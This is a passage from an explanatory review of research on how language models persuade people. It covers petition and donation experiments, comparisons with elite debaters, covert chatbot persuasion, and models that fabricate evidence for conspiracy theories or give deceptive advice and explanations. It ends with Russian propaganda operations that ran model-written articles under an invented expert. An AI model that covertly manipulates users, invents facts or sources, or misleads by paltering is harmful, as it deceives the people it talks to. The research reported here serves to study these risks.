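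In the August experiment, the models always tried to persuade people as instructed. In November, the researchers found only one conversation in which a model, Claude, set out both sides instead. The models were also more persuasive than real campaign videos. On tuition fees, a conversation raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of up to a minute. These figures are based on how many people ended up on the model's side, so they look larger than shifts on a 0–100 scale.

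The information instruction changed attitudes no more than the plain one, on average across all the models. The table shows the effect of each instruction for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
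| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues say the instruction helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence for the harm to GPT is stronger, because the effect was large and appeared in both experiments, which used different versions of GPT. The gains for Claude and Grok were small compared with their margins of error. The instruction seemed to help the older version of Gemini and hurt the newer one.

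The drop for GPT is surprising because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had been at their most persuasive with this instruction in the British study. Developers may have changed the models in the meantime. The topics may also explain part of the difference. Americans have argued about the minimum wage and illegal immigration for decades, so another statistic probably adds little to what they know. Two topics are too few to tell which explanation is right. All seven models are also at least a year old by December 2026, and since the instruction's effect changed between versions, it may work differently on their successors.

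Chen and colleagues wanted to see what the models were doing differently, so they had one language model look for recurring strategies in samples of the conversations. Another rated all 4,790 conversations for ten of those strategies. A research assistant checked the ratings for 100 conversations and agreed with the model more closely on some strategies than on others. The researchers then compared each rating with how far the person's opinion had moved on a five-point scale.

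| Strategy | Change in opinion for each extra point of rating |
|---|---|
| Suggesting something to do, such as contacting a representative | +0.379 |
| Naming sources and giving numbers | +0.007 (no clear link) |
| Admitting uncertainty or drawbacks | −0.117 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.334 |

This table is not a reliable guide to how to persuade people, because the models chose their strategies partly in response to the person. A model is more likely to suggest writing to a senator once someone agrees with it, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps disagreeing. Suggestions would then be associated with large changes of opinion, and rebuttals with small ones, even if neither had any effect. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and give a similar warning.

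The result for sources and numbers may not contradict the British finding about claim density, because Chen and colleagues did not count claims. A model can make twenty checkable claims without naming a source, or cite one official report at length while making very few claims. The randomized comparison of instructions is harder to reconcile with the British finding. The information instruction led the models to use more sources and numbers and fewer appeals to moral values, but on these two subjects people were no more persuaded on average.

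## Experiments with conversations: action, duration and comparison with skilled people

A change of opinion may not lead to action, so Kobi Hackenburg and four colleagues measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 British adults talked to language models for about seven minutes. In most conversations, the model tried to get the person to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition by the civil liberties group Liberty. The control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.

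To sign the petition, people had to visit another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who finished. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September and by 19.7 points in March, when the researchers used different instructions and some newer models. These effects are similar to, and often larger than, those of canvassers and message campaigns in other petition experiments, although those experiments vary a lot.

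The conversations had less effect on donations. In September, participants could give part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 to the organisation behind the petition. Those whom a model had urged to sign gave about 8 pence more than the control group, but the models were arguing for signing the petition, so any effect on donations was incidental.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The March experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 people.

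| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any, all or none of the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
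| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence that the cause is important and urgent | 16.2 |

The overall average of 19.7 implies that the four strategies in the middle averaged about 19 points. With 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points between any two strategies. The combined strategy's lead over facts about the issue is therefore probably real, but its lead over planning may not be.

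Several of these strategies are much older than language models. Leventhal's tetanus booklet used an implementation intention when it asked students to plan a time for their injection. Commitment escalation resembles the "foot in the door" technique, which the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested in 1966. They found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a bigger one later.

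Emotional activation tests the appeal to emotion fairly directly, which the British study of eight instructions did not do. It worked, but so did all the other strategies. The choice of strategy mattered much more for opinions, where effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in September, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across the eight strategies in March it was 0.18. With so few conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in September and from −0.6 to 0.8 in March, so these figures alone can't rule out a fairly strong link.

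Comparing the instructions directly gives better evidence. In September, the instruction to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions. But the effect on signing was similar, at 12 percentage points for facts and 13 for the other instructions.

One explanation is that changing an opponent's mind and getting a supporter to act are different tasks. Suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 residents favour a flood wall, but only 100 of those 500 have signed a petition for it.

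| | Supporters | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 500 | 100 |
| After facts convert 50 opponents, one in five of whom signs | 550 | 110 |
| After a reminder gets 100 existing supporters to sign | 500 | 200 |

An opinion poll would show that the facts worked and the reminder failed, while a count of signatures would favour the reminder. Similarly, Hackenburg and his colleagues found that conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits what political scientists know about turnout. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, researchers sent some households a letter listing who in the neighbourhood had voted and promising an updated list afterwards. The letter raised turnout by about 8 percentage points without arguing for any candidate.

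In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models substantially changed belief in both directions, but arguing for a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote. Posts written for researchers are a weak test of what people would share with friends, but the result is another reason not to assume that a change in belief will change what people do.

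Opinion surveys may therefore understate how much a propagandist can gain from people who already agree. But signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and the same conversation might be much less effective at getting someone to attend a demonstration.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

Models roughly matched people in the studies that Hölbling and colleagues combined, but most early experiments compared them with amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much more skilled persuaders for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a model. The models, which included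 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information strategy.

The 56 expert debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers helped them by letting them choose the ten positions, paying them for about eight hours of preparation and paying them more the closer they came to matching the models. The researchers also held a tournament for 1,154 amateurs and invited about the top tenth to compete. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

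| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited amateurs | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models were also better at converting opponents. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people from the various human groups.

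The researchers found no individual who matched the models. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about 4 points below the models' average. Most persuaders held a couple of dozen conversations or fewer, so the researchers used a method that pulled individual estimates towards the group average. This could hide an exceptional persuader, but they did not find one when they removed the adjustment either.

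In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This offers no support for the idea that the humans lost because they argued too drily, but persuaders chose their own approach, so the approach may still make a difference.

The format favoured the models somewhat. Debaters train to speak in front of judges, and canvassers train to meet people in person, but here both had to type. They could not paste in prepared answers or write while their partner was replying.

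### Making a model write at human speed

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the model that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone's opinion, and what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

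An unrestricted model sent about 294 words per reply almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54. When the researchers made the models match the debaters' average length and speed, the models tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which fits the earlier evidence on claim density. But the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and did just as well as the restricted models, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also changed length, speed and claims together. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell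 by about 7.

For covert propaganda, the restricted models' tie with coached champions may matter more than the unrestricted models' lead. Someone who receives 300 words instantly may guess that a machine wrote them, and participants did find the restricted models more human. An operation that wants its accounts to pass as ordinary people might therefore have to give up the advantage of speed. This evidence suggests that its model could still argue about as well as a coached champion, and the model could also hold thousands of conversations at once.

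### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People gave 6.6 pence more than a control group after talking to a canvasser, and 21.3 pence more after talking to the model. Most of the difference between the model and the canvassers came from larger gifts, although the model also persuaded slightly more people to give something.

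The researchers had told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, such as that 50 pence buys a meal, which give the listener a reason to act. Facts about the issue, such as that a million children are hungry, show that a problem is serious, and these were the least effective in the petition experiment. Evidence of impact did at least as well there, though it was not among the top three strategies.

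The donation experiment also compared a model with people, rather than one strategy with another, so it can't show that impact facts produced the gifts. Participants rated the model above the canvassers on all seven psychological mechanisms the researchers asked about. The largest differences were in making a plan and building commitment, which the model's instruction had not emphasised. The model may have done these things anyway, or people who had just given money may have rated everything about their partner highly. Both results are consistent with a simpler conclusion, that a direct request from a capable model gets many people to do something small and easy, almost regardless of the reasons it gives.

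### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the British study again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the comparison with skilled people, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) |
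|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 (could be chance) |

Opinions seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If an effect of 12.9 points shrank by 60% every month, ten months would leave

12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 points,

which is far less than 1.9. The two studies used different models and subjects, however, and the 1.9 points have a margin of error of about 1.5.

The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness towards them. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but not for the 11 points that disappeared. Some of the lost effect may reflect real changes of mind that people forgot, and some may reflect only momentary agreement.

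When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal had a detectable effect on giving.

Changes in moral judgements may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on these judgements was at least as large after two weeks as immediately after the conversation. But the experiment had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely distinguishable from chance.

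A single conversation is therefore much more useful to a propagandist the day before a vote than ten months earlier. Repeated conversations might build up a lasting effect, but the people in these follow-ups had mostly talked about each policy only once.

### Outside a paid survey

The participants who talked to debaters and models received about £12 an hour, or roughly £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. A campaign has to get people's attention some other way. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a model, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional methods.

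*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez and two colleagues, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for their own tasks. For some of them, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Over the eight weeks, the subject never came up for 40% of this group. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

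The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case, but this explains only part of the gap, since the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people whose chatbot made its case. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder might lose users.

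Concealment also made models less persuasive in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a model promoted it freely, but only 41% did when the model had to hide its intent.

Some writers conclude that the laboratory results have not carried over to the outside world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, says more cautiously that models probably do not out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory. The lack of visible effects is fairly weak evidence, because campaigns seldom publish their results and a 2-point shift in public opinion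 would be hard to trace to its cause. The chatbot experiment is stronger evidence, but it tested short asides from an assistant, not messages from a stranger who set out to argue.

American campaigns tried that more direct approach in the 2026 midterm elections. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, they experimented with models that exchange text messages with voters, mostly to hear their views but sometimes to persuade them. Those voters can ignore the message, ask a friend about it or hear from the other side an hour later. To measure how much the messages persuade voters under these conditions, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters the model contacts and include those who never reply in the results.

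## Experiments on false evidence and false authority

In the British conversations, models changed opinions most when they supplied many facts, which listeners had little chance to check. A propagandist might therefore expect invented facts to work as well as real ones. They might even work better, since a writer can make them fit the argument exactly.

### Permission to invent

Of the four instructions in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, the one that let models make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources produced the most persuasive arguments. The company suggested that people may not always check what they read, but it did not report how often the models made things up. The instruction also asked for a "maximally convincing" argument, while the one for logical reasoning did not. Carrasco-Farré found that Claude also wrote more about harm and cheating when it could invent facts. Any of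 these differences could have made the arguments more persuasive.

In their British study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest version of Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information instruction. The fabricating model was 0.73 points less persuasive, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six (*p* = .157).

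This was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims, and each adds 0.30 points to the persuasive effect, the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated. Suppose also that a false claim is twice as persuasive as a true one. The instruction to fabricate would then add only

20 × 0.025 × 0.30 = 0.15 points.

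The margin of error was about 1 point either way, so the experiment would almost certainly have missed a gain of that size.

The two studies also compared fabrication with different things. The British study compared it with a model that already used as many facts as it could, while the Anthropic experiment compared it with arguments built on reasoning or rhetoric, which may have contained few facts of any kind. A model that can invent statistics can easily add more of them. The Anthropic result may therefore mean only that more evidence persuades better than less, whether or not it is real.

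### False claims without an order to lie

Models also made false claims without being told to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, although all the messages came from a single model. Of the claims, 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

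The most persuasive models became much less accurate when told to use information.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, in the second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, in the third experiment | 72% | 82% |

These percentages understate how many more false claims people heard, because the number of claims rose as well. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and at most 10 otherwise. A rough calculation gives

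25 × 0.62 ≈ 15 true claims and 10 false ones,

10 × 0.78 ≈ 8 true claims and 2 false ones.

People who talked to the model under the information instruction therefore heard about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. About half of the 15 extra claims were false.

The way models generate text may explain this. A model told to give many facts about mortgage rates can begin with well-documented ones, which appear often in its training text. Once it has used those, an argument full of figures is most likely to continue with another figure, and predicting words does not involve checking whether that figure is right. Jones and Bergen call such accidental false statements hallucinations. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly.

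Selecting replies for persuasiveness can have a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model could score a convincing false draft as highly as a convincing true one. Adding the reward model to open models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' program predicted would be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

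Accuracy can improve without a loss of persuasiveness, however. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. Results for commercial models were less consistent. GPT-4.5 made more false claims than GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older. The update that made GPT-4o so much more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 points.

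Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conditions with the same total number of claims and found no sign that those with more false claims were more persuasive. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of extra persuasive force.

### Whether listeners notice

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants talked to a model, a debater or another persuader, then rated how far they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. If the relationship is linear, differences in accuracy explain about 0.25% (0.05²) of the variation in the ratings.

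Inaccurate claims were also associated as strongly as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with changes of opinion. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The gap is uncertain with only 13 groups, but it provides no evidence that listeners discounted false claims.

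The correlation of 0.05 does not show that people would miss every lie. A claim may count as inaccurate because it gets a date or a percentage wrong, and few people would call that lying even if they noticed it. The researchers also did not randomly vary how many claims were false. Still, if people could detect falsehood at all well, they should have become more suspicious of the less accurate persuaders, and they hardly did. Some of those persuaders were human, and some models were more accurate on average than the people they competed with.

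### Arguments for conspiracy theories

Most of the British political positions had real evidence on both sides. Conspiracy theories are harder to argue for honestly, because there is usually little good evidence for them. In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

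The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove nearly all safeguards. When the model argued for a theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which complied with requests to promote the theories in 97% of conversations and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. There was no control group, but simple drift in people's answers could not explain large shifts in opposite directions.

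The average doesn't show that large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The model could make many people take a theory somewhat more seriously, but it less often changed their minds completely.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, which makes it a much stronger test of what falsehood contributes than the British experiment. When the model argued for a theory, 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment, while the number of relevant checkable claims per conversation stayed at about 12. Belief in the theory rose by only 4.55 points. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

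Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. This happened about 15% of the time, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

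which is close to the 4.55 points measured. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to promote the theories. By this calculation, though, weaker persuasion in the remaining conversations accounts for about half of it.

The loss of false claims may not fully explain even that weaker persuasion. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. A model told to be truthful may also add context, express uncertainty or mention opposing evidence, any of which could make it less persuasive. The second and third experiments also used separate samples, so participants were not randomised between them.

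The accurate but misleading conversations resemble the tobacco industry's selective sharing. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model can list real government secrets and cover-ups and leave the listener to conclude that the theory under discussion is probably true too. Inventing evidence made the task easier, but GPT-4o could mislead people without doing so.

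The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Among the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims changed beliefs the most. A comparison of three models that differ in many ways cannot establish a rule, but these results do not suggest that each additional false claim makes an argument more persuasive.

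People in the first two experiments rated the model that promoted their theory as giving stronger arguments and more new information than the model that argued against it. They also found it less adversarial and no more biased. A combined analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer the misleading model. Either way, people could not infer that a model was honest from how pleasant and informative the conversation was.

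An immediate correction reversed the new beliefs. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after the model refuted the false claims in a second conversation. On average, participants in the first experiment believed their theory 5.8 points less after the correction than they had at the start. But the researchers knew which claims were false and told participants at once that the model had misled them, while the target of a real campaign might never be told.

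### Misleading advice in a quiz

Many political opinions are neither right nor wrong, so a quiz can show more clearly how deception affects judgement. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

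| Advice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Truthful, from Claude | 82.4% |
| Truthful, from a person | 78.0% |
| None | 70.2% |
| Misleading, from a person | 62.4% |
| Misleading, from Claude | 55.1% |

Claude was better than people at both helping and misleading. Its misleading advice cost 15.1 points, while its truthful advice gained 12.2, which might suggest that deception is more powerful. But misleading advice had more answers to work on. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong, so truthful advice could improve only those answers, whereas misleading advice could spoil the 70.2% they got right:

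truthful: 12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 41% of the possible gain

misleading: 15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22% of the possible loss

By this measure, truthful advice was nearly twice as effective. This advantage would be expected when people have some relevant knowledge, because that knowledge makes them less likely to accept a wrong answer. Someone with no idea whether a foreign government funded a wall has much less reason to doubt a false claim about it. In a follow-up study, misleading advice from the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered the share of correct answers from 75.3% to 57.8%, so the danger was not limited to Claude.

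Participants also seemed to learn from experience. The share who followed Claude's misleading advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its truthful advice did not clearly fall. Liu and colleagues looked at cases in which someone remained at least 80% confident of the right answer even though Claude had argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference.

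This analysis was exploratory, and better-informed people are more likely both to notice an error and to ignore later advice. But it suggests how the quiz differs from the political conversations, where accuracy and suspicion were almost unrelated. Ten quiz questions give people several chances to notice a partner's error on something they know about, while a single conversation about an unfamiliar policy may give them none. A propagandist can also use a new account for each conversation.

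### The machine as an authority

A false claim can gain authority from the system that makes it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 589 Americans in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

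A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone therefore produced about 70% of the total effect in both cases, although it offered no reason for belief except that it came from an AI system.

A verdict of this kind leaves most of Walton's critical questions for expert opinion unanswered. Readers can see what the verdict is, but they cannot tell whether the system is competent in the subject, whether it has been reliable before or whether other experts agree. The explanation addresses only the question about evidence, and here it was misleading. People may still have had a sensible reason to trust the verdict, since they saw it in a university's study and had no warning that it would be deceptive. An anonymous account that called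 a headline false might have much less effect.

People who said they trusted AI were more affected by deceptive verdicts, but trust did not clearly change the additional effect of an explanation. This fits the idea that a verdict works through authority and an explanation partly through its content. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported trusting the system because it had just convinced them. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI changed their views more, whichever side the model took, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

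For false headlines, deceptive explanations were less convincing when their conclusion did not follow from the facts they gave. For true headlines, the difference could have been due to chance. But checking the logic will not reveal that a valid argument starts from an invented fact, and a propagandist can ask a model to write such an argument.

The paper's best-known result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, is weaker than it sounds. Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved in either direction. If someone rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. The difference may reflect how much room the ratings had to move. The researchers also had not planned this comparison.

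In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) mislabel an example from a set of trivia questions. They class as deceptive an explanation that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange, but flight recorders are orange. The 2025 results cover only the news headlines, so this mistake does not affect them.

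Confident wording might also make a speaker sound like an expert. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14, and Claude used more words of certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues estimate that those words account for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of nearly 8 points in getting people to follow its advice. But in the contest with debaters and canvassers, the models used fewer such words than people did and still won, so certain wording is not a general explanation for their success.

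### Invented experts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an invented human expert, such as the fictional Dr Lind who opposed lorries on the old bridge. Anthropic's instruction allowed made-up sources as well as made-up facts, so the results don't show whether an invented professor made an invented statistic more persuasive. Chen and colleagues' ratings of how often models named sources did not separate real sources from false ones.

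Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment came close to testing false authority. It presented the same article under different names, so at least one attribution had to be false, yet the trusted names still made the article more persuasive at first. A real expert's name should add as much persuasive force to a forged article, as long as readers believe the attribution.

An invented expert lacks the reputation that Oppenheimer had in 1951, so their credibility has to come from a title, an employer and perhaps a quotation. To measure the effect of these details, researchers could give people the same argument with no expert, with a named engineer, or with an engineer who has a university post and a published report. They could also let some readers use a search engine and record how many look the engineer up.

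## Observations of propaganda operations that use language models

At least one real propaganda operation has used an invented expert like the engineer Dr Lind. Several African news websites have published articles by Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia generated articles that ran under this name. OpenAI's investigators found 53 articles with Godsin's byline, but no record of him in Norway's national research database or the Bergen university library. His supposed photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Answering Walton's critical questions requires checks of this kind, which the editors who accepted the articles evidently did not make.

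Investigators learn about propaganda operations that use language models when propagandists accidentally leave a model's comments in the text they publish, when researchers archive a website before it disappears, and when developers examine the accounts they ban.

### Instructions left in French articles

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or distorted news, largely through CopyCop, a network of websites that look like news outlets. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites, some of which impersonated real newspapers, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 mainstream French press sources. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

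Language models sometimes add remarks about their task to the text they produce, and an operator who publishes thousands of articles without reading them will publish some of these remarks. The researchers used another model to search for such traces and found them on 50 of the 84 sites. Comments on the writing model's instructions or source appeared in 115 articles, claims to some expertise or identity in 81, and scraps of English in 42. Together these make up about 9% of the collection. The counts are approximate because nobody compared the search results with human readers' judgements.

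One article, about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, still contained a ten-point checklist of how the model had followed its instructions. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, changing the wording but keeping the substance, and to remove any mention of other media. The model was also supposed to condemn the French president and Ukraine's political and military leaders and to speak well of Vladimir Putin, and the article did attack Ukraine's army. If the source mentioned France's economic problems, the model was supposed to draw attention to them. According to the checklist, the source did not mention them, but the model added some criticism of the economy anyway.

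Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators systematically applied one fixed set of instructions, but the complete list comes from a single article. Remarks elsewhere, such as a note that the original had not mentioned President Macron, suggest that the operators used at least part of the list more widely.

### Fewer sources and more blame

The sites' articles differed from the press articles in ways that mostly match the instructions.

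| Measure | Propaganda sites | Mainstream press |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score (share of sentences that are quotations) | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | 10% | 2.5% |

The propaganda articles were also vaguer, and more negative throughout. Measured with the most specialised of the tone-analysis programs, their negativity rose towards the end, while that of the press articles stayed fairly steady. One article about thefts of expensive bicycles ended by accusing Macron's government of ignoring the problem and so worsening an economic crisis. Icard and colleagues describe such endings as mixing exaggeration with an appeal to fear. The models that Jose and colleagues asked to write propaganda also exaggerated more than human propagandists.

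These articles are weak appeals to reason because they give readers fewer quoted statements to check and more of the writer's opinion. The operators wanted the articles to praise and blame, whereas the models in the British conversation experiments persuaded best when they made many factual claims. No one has measured whether the French articles persuaded anyone, or whether more facts would have made them more persuasive.

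The operators instructed the model to remove the names of real news organisations, although their sites imitated such organisations. Of the 81 texts that claim expertise or an identity, nearly all are on one site, and in most the model presents itself as an expert with more than 30 years of experience. The operators had probably given the model that role to improve its writing and may not have meant readers to see it. The claim fails most of Walton's questions about appeals to expert opinion, because the expert has no name or employer.

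None of the scores measures truth. The objectivity score, for example, is roughly

objectivity = factual markers / (factual markers + subjective words),

where factual markers include names, dates and amounts. A passage with six markers and two subjective words scores 6/8, or 0.75. If the writer adds an invented institute and an invented date, the score rises to 8/10, or 0.80. An invented quotation would raise the quotation score in the same way.

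The comparison also can't separate the model's habits from the propagandists', because the two sets of articles differ in author, purpose and kind of outlet. Poor sourcing appears in other propaganda too. Icard and colleagues cite a study of 100 articles from propaganda sites that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, identified in 2023. Annotators found adequate sources in 35% of them, compared with 80% of mainstream articles.

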